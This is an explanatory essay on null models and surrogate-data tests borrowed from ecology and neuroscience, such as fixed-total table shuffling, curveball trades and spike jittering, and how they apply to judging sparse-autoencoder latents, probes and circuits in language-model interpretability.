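# Null models from neuroscience and ecology applied to neural network interpretability

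## What a null model is and what is claimed about language models

A null model is a procedure for generating randomised data or systems that lack a claimed effect but keep certain other properties of the real ones. Researchers use one to find out whether a pattern they have noticed needs a special explanation or would have appeared anyway. Ecologists had used null models for over eighty years when *Statistical challenges in null model analysis* (Gotelli and Ulrich, 2012) reviewed the practice, and neuroscientists use them on recordings of nerve cells and maps of the brain's wiring. Researchers now also need them in interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside trained neural networks, especially language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Interpretability researchers search very large collections of internal numbers for meaningful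 patterns, and a search of that size will turn up patterns that look meaningful whether or not they are.

A randomised dataset generated from a null model is called a surrogate. In *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz give the example of a series made with two lines of arithmetic. Each hidden value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, and the recorded value is the cube of the hidden value, rescaled. The result resembles a biological recording in which quiet stretches alternate with violent bursts. The bursts come from the cubing, which represents a distorting instrument, but a researcher could mistake them for the activity of a large group of neurons that synchronise now and then. A surrogate with the same overall spread of values and the same correlations over time, but otherwise random, bursts in the same way, so synchronising neurons aren't needed to explain the bursts.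 Schreiber and Schmitz describe the method as a search for the least interesting explanation that the data cannot rule out.

### The test in four steps

1. Choose a test statistic, a single number that measures the claimed effect. Schreiber and Schmitz warn against tuning it on the data, even informally, because the surrogates get no such tuning and the comparison stops being fair.
2. State which properties of the real data the surrogates will keep.
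3. Generate some number B of surrogates and compute the statistic on each, using exactly the analysis that the real data went through. When Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, looked for repeating patterns in the firing of neurons, every surrogate recording passed through the same chopping into time bins and the same pattern search as the original.
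4. Compare the real value with the B surrogate values.

The comparison gives a p-value. If b of the surrogates score at least as high as the real data (or as low, if low values are the interesting ones), then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

The ones are there because, if the null hypothesis is true and the data have no structure beyond the preserved properties, the real dataset is one more draw from the null model. Its rank among the 1 + B values is then equally likely to be any rank, so the chance that it comes top is 1/(1 + B). With 20 surrogates the p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/21, about 0.048, however large the real effect is. With 19 the lowest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, which is why Schreiber and Schmitz give 19 as the minimum for a one-sided test at the usual 95% level. A two-sided test, which counts both unusually high and unusually low values, needs 39.

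A lot of published work leaves out the ones and reports b/B. Phipson and Smyth (2010) worked out the consequences in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 surrogates and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who uses b/B reports an effect whenever b is 0 or 1. If there is no effect, that happens with probability 2/21, or nearly 10%, which is about twice the intended rate of false positives (effects declared real although the preserved properties account for them). When b is 0, b/B also gives a p-value of zero, which would mean that the result could not be due to chance.

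All of this depends on the real data being, under the null hypothesis, just one more draw from the distribution that produced the surrogates. If the surrogates come from shuffling, that holds only when the shuffled items are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them changes nothing that matters under the null hypothesis. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) requires, more precisely, that the statistics computed on all the shuffled versions have the same joint distribution whichever version one starts from. Words in running text usually aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring words share a topic, an author and a language. Shuffling single words destroys this shared structure along with the effect being tested, so almost any statistic that is sensitive to topic will look extraordinary. Whole documents are more likely to be exchangeable.

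Hemerik and Goeman add the requirement that the permitted shuffles form a group in the mathematical sense, meaning that leaving the data alone counts as a shuffle, every shuffle has an inverse, and two shuffles in succession make another permitted one. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, which spread each original group evenly over the new groups. Balanced shuffles do not form a mathematical group, even though they seem fairer than leaving the split to chance, and tests built on them produce too many false positives.

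### Keeping too little and keeping too much

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Gotelli and Ulrich report figures from ecology that show how much results depend on it. Ecologists call a table of species and islands nested when the species on a poor island are a subset of those on richer islands, and one proposed cause is that species die out in a regular order. If the null model places species on islands at random with no constraints, most real tables come out significantly nested. If it keeps the row and column totals (how many islands each species occupies, and how many species each island holds), only about 10% do. Researchers who used the unconstrained null were attributing to orderly extinction a pattern that arises because some species are common and some islands are hospitable.

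*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* calls a null model a "strawman" if it leaves out known facts that would explain the result, and estimates that this problem has affected more than three thousand studies in the field over a decade. A matched null avoids the problem by keeping the simpler properties that could produce the effect on their own.

A null model can preserve too much of the data. Suppose competition between species has made some of them rare. A null that keeps each species' total then keeps part of the effect of competition, and the test will tend to miss it. A null that keeps everything reproduces the real data each time, so the test can detect nothing. Gotelli and Ulrich acknowledge this objection but still prefer the stricter null, partly because it is more parsimonious and partly because biogeographers can seldom check their findings by experiment. The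 second reason is weaker for language models, because experiments on them are easy to run.

A result that fails to beat the surrogates is therefore hard to interpret. Schreiber and Schmitz used 99 surrogates to test a monthly climate index from 1866 to 1994 for nonlinear dynamics, and the real series did not stand out. They thought it more likely that one monthly series captures too little of the climate's behaviour for the test to work than that the climate is linear. A result that does beat the surrogates shows only that the preserved properties are not enough to explain the data, not what else is going on. Gotelli and Ulrich point out that rejecting the null would establish the researcher's favoured explanation only if there were no third possibility.

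### Three ways to make a surrogate

The most direct way to make surrogate data is to shuffle the existing data. The surrogates contain exactly the measured values in a different arrangement, and the researcher doesn't need an equation for how those values arose. But some properties are hard to hold fixed while shuffling everything else.

A second way is to fit a distribution to the data, for instance one with the same averages and correlations, and draw new data from it. This is more flexible, but Schreiber and Schmitz note that it is biased against finding a true effect. The distribution is fitted so that the real data are very likely under it, and other draws scatter around them, so the real data look more typical than they should.

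Researchers can also build a second neural network for comparison, with the same architecture but random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Neuroscientists can't do the same with a brain, since nobody can grow a second one with its connections scrambled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the random-network comparison as a routine check. It is a broad test of whether a finding depends on anything the network learned.

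### What researchers claim to find in a language model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates through a stack of layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how each layer computes something and adds the result back to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 numbers. Such a list is also a point in a 768-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions in that space. How far a token's activations extend along a given direction is a single number, which might rise, for example, whenever the text is in French.

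It would be convenient if each of the 768 numbers had one meaning, but a single component of a model typically responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull these apart. It is a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, nearly all of whose entries are zero, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h. Written out, with a fixed offset c and dictionary directions w₁, w₂ and so on, the approximation is

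ĥ = c + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each token. A feature is a property of the input that the model is claimed to represent. Many papers use "feature" for both, which is confusing because it is often unclear whether a given latent corresponds to any feature.

Latents come without names, so researchers usually label one by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Because a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of latents, researchers hand much of this work to another language model. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes one such automatic labeller. On a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, its labels scored 24.5 points higher in "generative accuracy" than those on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, and 6.7 points higher on a measure concerned with the model's output. A comparison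 like this ranks labellers, but researchers need a null model to find out what score a fluent label would get on a latent that stands for nothing.

A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train to read a property from a language model's activations without changing the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers train probes at each layer to find where, for instance, signals related to truthfulness are easiest to read. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. Circuits made of large parts of the model tend to be dense and hard to read, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason some researchers now build circuits from SAE latents.

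With these tools researchers make claims of roughly five kinds:

- A latent stands for a concept, such as legal language or the name of a city.
- Two latents are related, because they are active on the same tokens, or avoid each other, more than one would expect.
- A direction or a shape in the space of activations is meaningful. An example would be the claim that the months of the year lie in a ring.
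- The model represents a property, for instance whether a sentence is true, because a probe can read it.
- A circuit does a task, so that the rest of the model is more or less unnecessary for it.

Each claim has a less interesting alternative explanation. Two latents that are both active on most tokens will overlap a great deal whatever they represent, and a flexible enough probe may learn the property from its training examples without the model computing it. The right null model depends on which alternative explanation the researcher wants to rule out.

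The claim that a latent stands for a concept may mean only that the latent is active when the concept is present, or it may mean that the model uses the latent to produce text about the concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates the two. The researchers paired each latent with the next-token concept most over-represented among its activations, and accepted the pairing if the concept was more than four times as common there as its base rate. All 16 of their null candidates failed this test, as they should. The researchers then intervened on latents that had passed and compared them with control latents of similar activity. Passing only imperfectly predicted whether a latent had the specific effect its concept implied. They acknowledge that the intervention test may miss real effects. Either way, testing the statistical association against a null cannot establish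 whether the model uses the latent to produce text about the concept.

### Many tests at once

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. This kind of scan divides the head into small cubes called voxels, and the standard analysis tests whether each voxel's signal changed while the photographs were showing. They tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001 and found 16 that responded, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

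At that threshold, about eight voxels should pass by chance alone. The team had also smoothed the images, as is normal, which makes neighbouring voxels cross the threshold together, so sixteen is not surprising. The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. Once the team corrected for it, no voxel was significant, even at a much laxer threshold of 0.25.

Bennett and colleagues tried two kinds of correction. One controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The other controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, and it misses fewer true effects. Neither was new, and every major brain-imaging package included such corrections. Even so, in the journal version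 of the study they found that only 193 of 260 relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons, as had 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session.

Interpretability researchers who use an SAE are in much the same position. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies GPT-2 small on a task where it must finish a sentence with the right name. The researchers compared each of 24,576 latents between the prompts where the model succeeded and those where it failed. At p < 0.001, about 25 latents would pass by chance. The researchers corrected for this with Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, rather than a false-discovery-rate correction, because they planned to compare every latent that passed with its published description. That seems the right choice, since a plausible description would make a false positive hard to give up.

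Correcting for many tests requires a large number of surrogates. A Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 latents is 0.05/24,576, or about two in a million. With B surrogates, the p-value cannot go below 1/(1 + B), so a researcher would need nearly half a million surrogates before any latent could pass. Estimating the p-value as b/B, where b is the number of surrogates with a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, removes this limit but creates a worse problem, because it allows p-values of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if there are no real differences, about 30 genes get a p-value of zero and remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

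A better solution is to repeat the whole search on each surrogate. For each shuffle, the researcher computes the statistic for every latent and keeps only the largest value, then compares the largest real value with these maxima. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the researchers measured the difference in a latent's average activation between two groups of inputs and shuffled the group labels 200 times. The largest difference under shuffled labels averaged 1.43, and the largest real one was 31.55. No shuffle reached the real value, so p is 1/201, just under 0.005. The researchers also found that dividing each difference by the latent's spread would have made the shuffled values larger than the real ones, because under shuffling the spread was mostly noise from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

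Testing the maximum guards against chance findings in a long search, but not against a shuffle that destroys too much structure. The dead salmon had no brain activity to find, whereas a language model's activations have real structure, much of it due only to which words are common and which latents are often active. With enough text, tests against a weak null will reject it for thousands of latents, with p-values small enough to survive any correction for multiple comparisons.

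## Birds on islands: shuffling a table while keeping its totals

Ecologists have argued for decades about how much of the pattern in which species live on which islands comes merely from some species being common and some islands being hospitable. The argument began when Jared Diamond (1975) reported that some pairs of bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, never shared an island. For example, the Bismarck black myzomela lived on 23 of 41 surveyed islands, and the black sunbird lived on 14 others. The two birds are about the same size and both sip nectar with curved bills, so Diamond argued that competition kept them apart. He called such pairings forbidden combinations and took them as evidence that competition determines which birds live together.

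If the sunbird's 14 islands were a random pick from the 41, it would share about eight of them with the myzomela, and the chance of sharing none would be below one in ten million. But an archipelago contains many pairs of species, and most are less striking. Two species that each occupy a single island out of 41 will, by chance, be on different islands 40 times out of 41. Rare species therefore produce plenty of "forbidden" pairs even without competition.

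Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff (1979) turned this kind of objection into a test. They represented the birds as a table with a row for each species, a column for each island and a 1 wherever the species was present, and compared it with random tables. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (Fout, Fosdick and Hitt, 2020) describes the three constraints on these random tables. Each island had the same number of species as in the real table, each species occurred on the same number of islands, and each species was placed only on islands of about the size where it really lived. Many real tables looked much like the random ones, so Connor and Simberloff concluded that nobody could infer Diamond's rules from such patterns. The debate that followed was still going on when Gotelli published *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (2000).

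### When the null contains the effect

Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied that competition already affects the totals, so a test whose null model keeps them can fail to detect it. Suppose competition had left the sunbird on 2 of the 41 islands, neither with myzomelas. If those 2 islands were picked at random, the chance of no overlap would be 18/41 × 17/40, or about 0.19, so the test would not detect the exclusion even though it is complete.

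Robert Colwell and David Winkler (1984), who worked with simulated communities, named this the Narcissus effect. It arises whenever researchers build surrogates from data already shaped by the effect they are testing for. Better shuffling cannot fix it, because the table doesn't record where the sunbird would have lived without its rival. That information has to come from outside the table, such as from experiments or a survey of which islands have suitable habitat.

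Loosening the totals can make a pattern look far more significant than it is. Bruce Patterson and Wirt Atmar (1986) tested whether a table of 26 mammal species on 28 mountain ranges in the American Southwest was nested, meaning that the species on poorer ranges are subsets of those on richer ones. Their random tables kept the number of species on each range but kept each species' own total only roughly, and the test gave a p-value of 9 × 10⁻²⁰. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Exact Sampling and Counting for Fixed-Margin Matrices*, repeated the test with both sets of totals exact and got 0.032. The real table scored 63 on the measure of nestedness, where lower means more nested. The looser random tables all scored 180 or more, while the exact ones averaged 81. Nearly all of the apparent nestedness came from some mammals being widespread and others rare.

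### The checkerboard score

Diamond's forbidden pairs are an awkward test statistic, since one stray bird on one island is enough to spoil a perfect exclusion. Lewis Stone and Alan Roberts (1990) proposed a graded measure. If two species occupy r₁ and r₂ islands and share S of them, their checkerboard score is

(r₁ − S)(r₂ − S).

This is the number of ways to pick one island that has the first species but not the second, and another that has the second but not the first. The four table cells for those two species and islands form a small checkerboard, with 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other. The score for the table is the average over all pairs of species.

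Gotelli uses this invented table to illustrate the calculations:

| Species | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Species A and E share two sites, so they score (3 − 2)(3 − 2) = 1. A and C share none and score 3 × 2 = 6, as do C and E. B and C score 2, as do C and D, and the other five pairs score 0. The ten scores add up to 17, so the average is 1.7.

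There is little evidence of exclusion here, even though species C never shares a site with another species. The table is small enough to list every arrangement with the same row and column totals. There are 236, and 56 of them score 17 or more, so p is 56/236, or about 0.24. C's isolation is unremarkable when one site holds four of the five species and four sites hold only one species each.

The column totals also fix the total number of coincidences. A site with c species contributes c(c − 1)/2 of them, so every table with these totals contains 1 + 6 = 7. If some pairs coincide less often than in the average surrogate, others must coincide more often. Straka, Caldarelli and colleagues (2017), in *From Ecology to Finance (and Back?)*, cite a related result: the number of checkerboards in a table differs only by a constant from its togetherness, which counts cases where two species are both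 present on one island and both absent from another. A high checkerboard score for a whole table is therefore poor evidence that species mostly avoid each other. Ulrich and Gotelli (2013), in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, found that the same null model can classify one table as segregated, aggregated and nested at once. They suggest breaking the result down into individual pairs, which suits SAE researchers because they usually want to know about particular pairs of latents.

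### Shuffling without changing the totals

Larger tables have too many alternatives to list. Miller and Harrison counted about 2.7 × 10³⁹ for the mountain mammals. Researchers instead sample from the alternatives, usually by starting from the real table and making small changes.

The basic step in the shuffle is to reverse a checkerboard, such as the one A and C form in the table above. A is at site 4 but not site 5, and C is at site 5 but not site 4, so moving A to site 5 and C to site 4 leaves every total unchanged. Richard Brualdi (1980) proved that a sequence of such swaps can turn any table into any other with the same totals.

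If a program always makes one of the available swaps, chosen at random, it will visit tables with many checkerboards more often than others, which biases the surrogates towards the pattern being tested. The table above has 17 checkerboards and so allows 17 swaps, whereas other tables with the same totals allow as few as 14. The smallest standard example has three rows and three columns, both with totals 1, 2 and 1. Five tables have these totals. Four of them allow three swaps and the fifth allows four, so the program spends 4/16 of its time on the fifth table, or 25% instead of the 20% that equal sampling would give.

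Ravi Kannan, Prasad Tetali and Santosh Vempala (1999) proved that a small change removes the bias. The program picks two rows and two columns at random. If they form a checkerboard, it makes the swap, and if they don't, it counts the current table once more. Moving from one table to a neighbouring one is then as likely as moving back, and in the long run the program visits all tables equally often.

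Blind picking wastes most of its attempts when a table is nearly empty. Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014), in *The Babe Ruth Algorithm*, proposed a faster method, now known as curveball, modelled on children trading baseball cards. One step goes as follows:

1. Pick two islands at random and list the species on each.
2. Set aside the species that both islands have.
3. Exchange a random selection of the remaining species, one for one.

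A trade leaves each island with the same number of species and each species on the same number of islands. Corrie Carstens (2015) proved that curveball also samples all tables with the same totals equally often, by an argument like the one for blind swaps. On a half-filled table of 100 rows and 100 columns, Strona and colleagues needed about 50,000 swaps to scramble the original as fully as possible, but fewer than 200 trades. Each trade takes longer than a swap, but curveball was still about twenty times faster. They report that the method can handle tables of more than 100 million cells on an ordinary computer.

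### How often the tests go wrong

Gotelli compared nine null models, which combine three ways of treating the species totals (keeping them exactly, keeping them on average, or ignoring them) with the same three ways of treating the island totals. To measure false positives, Gotelli took the totals from a table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands and generated random tables in which no species affected another. Gotelli tested each combination of null model and statistic on 100 of these tables, with 1,000 surrogates for each table. With a threshold of 5% at each end, about 10 of the 100 should be significant by chance.

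The three null models that keep every species' total exactly did not exceed this, and Gotelli calls them invulnerable to false positives. Gotelli also added growing amounts of noise to tables with real structure, to see which statistics would still detect the structure. The checkerboard score did well, but counting only perfect exclusions could miss real patterns in noisy data. These results shaped ordinary practice. EcoSim, a program ecologists use for null model analysis, by default generates 1,000 surrogates that keep both sets of totals, and computes the checkerboard score.

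Gotelli's random tables were of a particular kind, though. A species' chance of landing on an island depended on how common the species was and, in some of the tests, on how rich or large the island was. No species had a preference for particular islands. The formula that Fout and colleagues use for weighted sampling makes the importance of this clear. Let wᵢⱼ be the relative tendency of species i to live on island j. Take two tables that differ by a single swap, with species 1 on island 1 and species 2 on island 2 in the first table, and the other way round in the second. Their probabilities are in the ratio

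w₁₁w₂₂ / (w₁₂w₂₁).

If each weight is a factor for the species times a factor for the island, the factors cancel and the ratio is 1. The two tables are then equally likely, as the fixed-total shuffle assumes. The cancellation fails when forest birds prefer forested islands and shore birds prefer islands with beaches. Those preferences create checkerboards that the totals do not account for, even if the birds ignore one another.

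Ecologists have often reanalysed a table of 56 bird species on 28 islands of Vanuatu. With both totals fixed, Strona and colleagues found more checkerboards than chance would produce (p < 0.0001). Fout and colleagues also found a significant excess when they treated all tables with those totals as equally likely. When they instead assumed that one group of species preferred one group of islands by 15 to 1, and that the remaining species preferred the remaining islands to the same degree, the excess was no longer significant. They made up these preferences for illustration, so the analysis doesn't rule out competition, but it shows that preferences of that size could produce the excess without it.

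Guillaume Blanchet, Kevin Cazelles and Dominique Gravel (2020) went further in *Co-occurrence is not evidence of ecological interactions*, arguing that even a statistically solid association between two species is a poor guide to whether they interact. Species with similar needs gather in the same places, and species that do interact may show no association in a table of where each one lives. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks*, a review of methods for such tables by Neal, Cadieux and colleagues (2023), describes the debate on this point as lively. It is still fairly safe to conclude that fixing the totals rules out commonness and richness as explanations for an association, but not shared habitat.

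### Latents as species, tokens as islands

A sparse autoencoder yields the same kind of table. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, marks each latent as active or inactive on each token. With latents as rows and tokens as columns, a row total is the number of tokens on which a latent is active, and a column total is the number of latents active on a token.

Row totals differ enormously between latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents "dense" if they fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, while many others fire on one token in thousands. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, two latents that each fire on 1,000 tokens should coincide 100 times by chance, while two that each fire on 100 should coincide once, so ranking pairs by raw coincidence counts mostly ranks them by how often their latents fire.

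Column totals depend on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so every token has the same total. Latents therefore compete, and if K others activate more strongly on a token, a latent is set to zero even if its concept is present. The average effect is small. Each token has K(K − 1)/2 coincidences, and if the latents fired independently at the same rates, the average number would be higher by a fraction of roughly 1/K at most, or about 3% when K is 32. But in a large sample even this can be statistically significant. If a pair of latents had 10,000 expected coincidences, a 3% shortfall would be three standard deviations, and a researcher might conclude that the model keeps the two concepts apart. A shuffle that preserves the column totals produces the same shortfall, so comparing the data with it avoids this mistake.

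In other SAEs the number of active latents varies between tokens, which makes chance coincidences more common. Their expected number rises by a factor of about 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of the column totals divided by their mean. This follows from the formulas in Cimini, Carra and colleagues (2021), *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections*. If half the tokens have 20 active latents and half have 60, v is 0.5 and chance coincidences rise by a quarter. Cimini and colleagues compared four null models on a table of scientific fields and the countries that are strong in them. Two of the models kept only the fields' totals, and two also kept the countries' totals. At the same significance threshold, the number of pairs that passed could differ tenfold between models.

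Fixing the totals doesn't account for habitat, which for a latent corresponds to the type of text. Suppose two latents each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens. By chance, they should coincide 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 time. Now suppose 1,000 of the tokens are computer code and both latents fire only there. Even if the latents are otherwise unrelated, they should coincide 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 times.

A researcher who ignores text type would find this remarkable. *Beyond randomization*, a conference abstract about species co-occurrence, proposes calculating the exact probability for each pair instead of shuffling. Such a calculation, if it treats all tokens alike, puts the chance of ten or more coincidences at about one in twenty million. The phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data, is 0.09 over the whole sample and exactly zero within the code.

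### What studies of latents have used for comparison

The best-known study of latent co-occurrence, *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), found an effect of this kind and made it the focus. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through Google's Gemma-2-2b model. They recorded which of about 16,000 latents fired in each block of 256 tokens, and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same block. When they grouped the latents into two clusters by phi coefficient, one cluster was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. They called the clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain, and wanted to know whether latents in the same lobe also have similar directions in the model's activation space.

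They used two nulls. For the first, they clustered the latents again, this time by direction, and shuffled these new cluster labels. The real agreement between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled agreement. For the second, they replaced the latents' directions with random ones. A classifier that predicted a latent's lobe from its direction scored 74 standard deviations higher with the real directions than with the random ones.

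Both nulls break the link between direction and co-occurrence while leaving the co-occurrence table unchanged. This makes them suitable for testing the claim that lobes have a location. A stricter version would shuffle labels only among latents that fire about equally often, in case frequency affects both clusterings. Neither null can show that two latents in the code lobe have anything in common besides code. Li and colleagues don't claim that they do, but they use the word "functional" for latents that tend to fire together, so readers could easily infer it.

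Other studies work with co-occurrence without shuffling the table:

- *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups latents into 814 clusters. It scores each pair by normalised mutual information, a measure of how much the firing of one latent reveals about the other, and keeps the top 1% of pairs. A cut-off by rank keeps 1% of the pairs in random data too, so passing it is no evidence of a relationship.
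- *Look Before You Steer* (2026) includes co-activation among several measures that might predict how well a latent can steer a model. Many of its latents never fired on the 99 reference prompts, and the paper warns that the summary statistics are unreliable for that reason. An ecologist would call these species that no survey found.
- *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) does shuffle latents. It reassigns their activations to other latents by one fixed random permutation, which preserves the number and size of the activations on every input, and finds that reconstruction gets much worse. This is a sound test of whether the identity of a latent matters to the reconstruction. It could not test co-occurrence, because renaming the rows of a table leaves every coincidence in place.

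The closest match to a habitat null comes from work on models trained on biological data. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tests whether these models' internal geometry reflects which genes regulate each other. Genes that are active in the same cells might look related for that reason alone. The researchers therefore sorted pairs of genes into 25 groups, by how strongly their activity was correlated and how well connected they were, and shuffled the "regulates" labels only within each group. They call the choice of null model one of the most consequential decisions in the work.

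### A shuffle within text types

The same idea carries over to latents. The procedure below is a proposal that combines the ecological methods, not an established test.

1. Divide the text into types. The Pile labels every document with the part of the collection it came from, which gives a first division.
2. Pick two tokens at random from the same type and list the latents active on each.
3. Leave alone the latents that are active on both tokens, and deal the others back at random so that each token ends up with as many as before.
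4. Repeat until the average checkerboard score of the tables settles down, save the table as a surrogate, and continue for the next one.
5. For each pair of latents, compare the real number of coincidences with the surrogates.

This is curveball with each trade confined to a single type of text. It keeps each latent's firing count within each type and the number of active latents on each token. In the example above, the surrogates would average ten coincidences, so the pair would no longer stand out.

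The computation looks manageable. In the SAE that Li and colleagues used, about 41 of 16,000 latents are active on an average token. If every latent were active equally often, a random choice of two rows and two columns would find a checkerboard to swap only about once in 80,000 tries, but a trade between two tokens handles only about 80 entries. Successive trades produce nearly identical surrogates, however, so a researcher must make many trades between the surrogates they keep. Neighbouring tokens are also not exchangeable, so whole blocks of text may make better columns than single tokens.

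Choosing the types is harder. If all code is one type and only some of it is Python, two latents that respond to Python will still seem related. Latents in early layers often respond to a single token, and two that respond to "return" will coincide for a similarly trivial reason. Making each token value its own type would fix that, but narrow types bring back the Narcissus effect. If every document is its own type, the null preserves any association that arises because two latents follow a document's subject, so the test can't detect it. A shuffle within code would likewise remove the code lobe that Li and colleagues set out to study. Gotelli recommends running a series of related null models to see which assumption a pattern depends on. The equivalent here would be to report how many pairs still seem related as the types get narrower.

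No choice of types can remove all of the Narcissus effect, because training the SAE has already determined which latents exist. If an SAE merges two concepts that nearly always occur together into one latent, for example, they never appear in the table as a pair. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that one training method recovers every underlying feature, but the proof assumes that the data follow the paper's statistical model and meet specific conditions, which real activations may not do.

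Pairs that do survive may still not interact, as Blanchet and colleagues argue for species. Two latents may fire together because they respond to two aspects of the same phrase, without either affecting the other or the model's output. Language models have the advantage that researchers can intervene on them. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups latents that are active together on a handful of prompts about countries and facts relating to them, which is very little data for a co-occurrence test. But switching off the groups for particular countries or relations changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying them made the model give the corresponding wrong answers. These results are better evidence than any p-value from the table, though they show that a group affects the output, not that its members affect one another.

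To test whether one latent affects another, a researcher has to change the first and measure the second. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) does this in models trained on gene activity in single cells, and compares the resulting connections with an earlier map based on co-activation. Between 91% and 95% of the latents at the receiving end were the same, which the paper interprets as evidence that co-activation captures a real flow of information. But the two maps had no sending latents in common, so no connection could appear in both. Latents that fire often might appear at the receiving end of almost any map, so the overlap is weak evidence until it is compared with the overlap for random latents of equal frequency.

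## Spikes that coincide: moving events by a few milliseconds

Neuroscientists face a version of the habitat problem, with periods of time in place of habitats. Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond, and any two neurons will sometimes spike at nearly the same moment. In *Statistical Identification of Synchronous Spiking*, Harrison, Amarasingham and Kass describe two kinds of explanation for these coincidences. A direct connection or an immediate shared input might make the neurons spike within a few milliseconds of each other. Or something slower, such as a change in the stimulus or a wave of activity across the brain, might raise both neurons' spike rates for a few hundred milliseconds, making coincidences more common simply because both are spiking more often.

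The difference matters because precise timing would suggest that the exact moment of a spike carries information, and not only the number of spikes. It would not prove this, because, as Harrison and colleagues note, the brain might produce precise synchrony without other neurons using it.

### Jittering

The usual test moves every spike by a small random amount, which neuroscientists call jittering or dithering, and counts the coincidences again. Moving spikes by about 10 milliseconds removes any millisecond precision but hardly changes a rise in firing that lasts 300 milliseconds. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* points out that the jittered spikes give the expected number of coincidences without requiring an estimate of the firing rates, which is hard to make when most short windows contain few spikes or none.

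Hatsopoulos, Geman and colleagues (2003), in *At what time scale does the nervous system operate?*, based the method on a definite null hypothesis and applied it to the motor cortex of monkeys. Under this hypothesis, a spike is equally likely to fall anywhere within a small window. Amarasingham, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, give the exact version, interval jitter:

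1. Cut the recording into windows of, say, 20 milliseconds, with boundaries that do not depend on the spikes.
2. Move each spike to a random point in its own window, independently of all the others.
3. Count the coincidences, repeat many times, and compute the p-value from the rank of the real count.

The null hypothesis is that all arrangements of spikes within the windows are equally likely, given each neuron's spike count in each window. The counts are unrestricted and may rise and fall together or drift during the session. Two neurons can therefore be closely related and still satisfy the null, as long as the relationship appears only in their counts per window.

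For example, both neurons might fire exactly once in each of 40 windows, with 5 time bins per window. After jittering, the two spikes in a window share a bin with probability 1/5, so the surrogates average 40 × 1/5 = 8 coincidences, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 1/5 × 4/5), or about 2.5. If the real recording has 20 coincidences, that is almost five standard deviations above the average, and jittering would produce 20 or more about 2 times in 100,000.

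If these 40 windows were the only active part of a 1,000-bin recording, a null that scattered the spikes over the whole recording would produce an average of only 40 × 40 / 1,000 = 1.6 coincidences. Even 8 coincidences would then look significant. In the same way, two unrelated latents that fire only on code look related when the null ignores text type.

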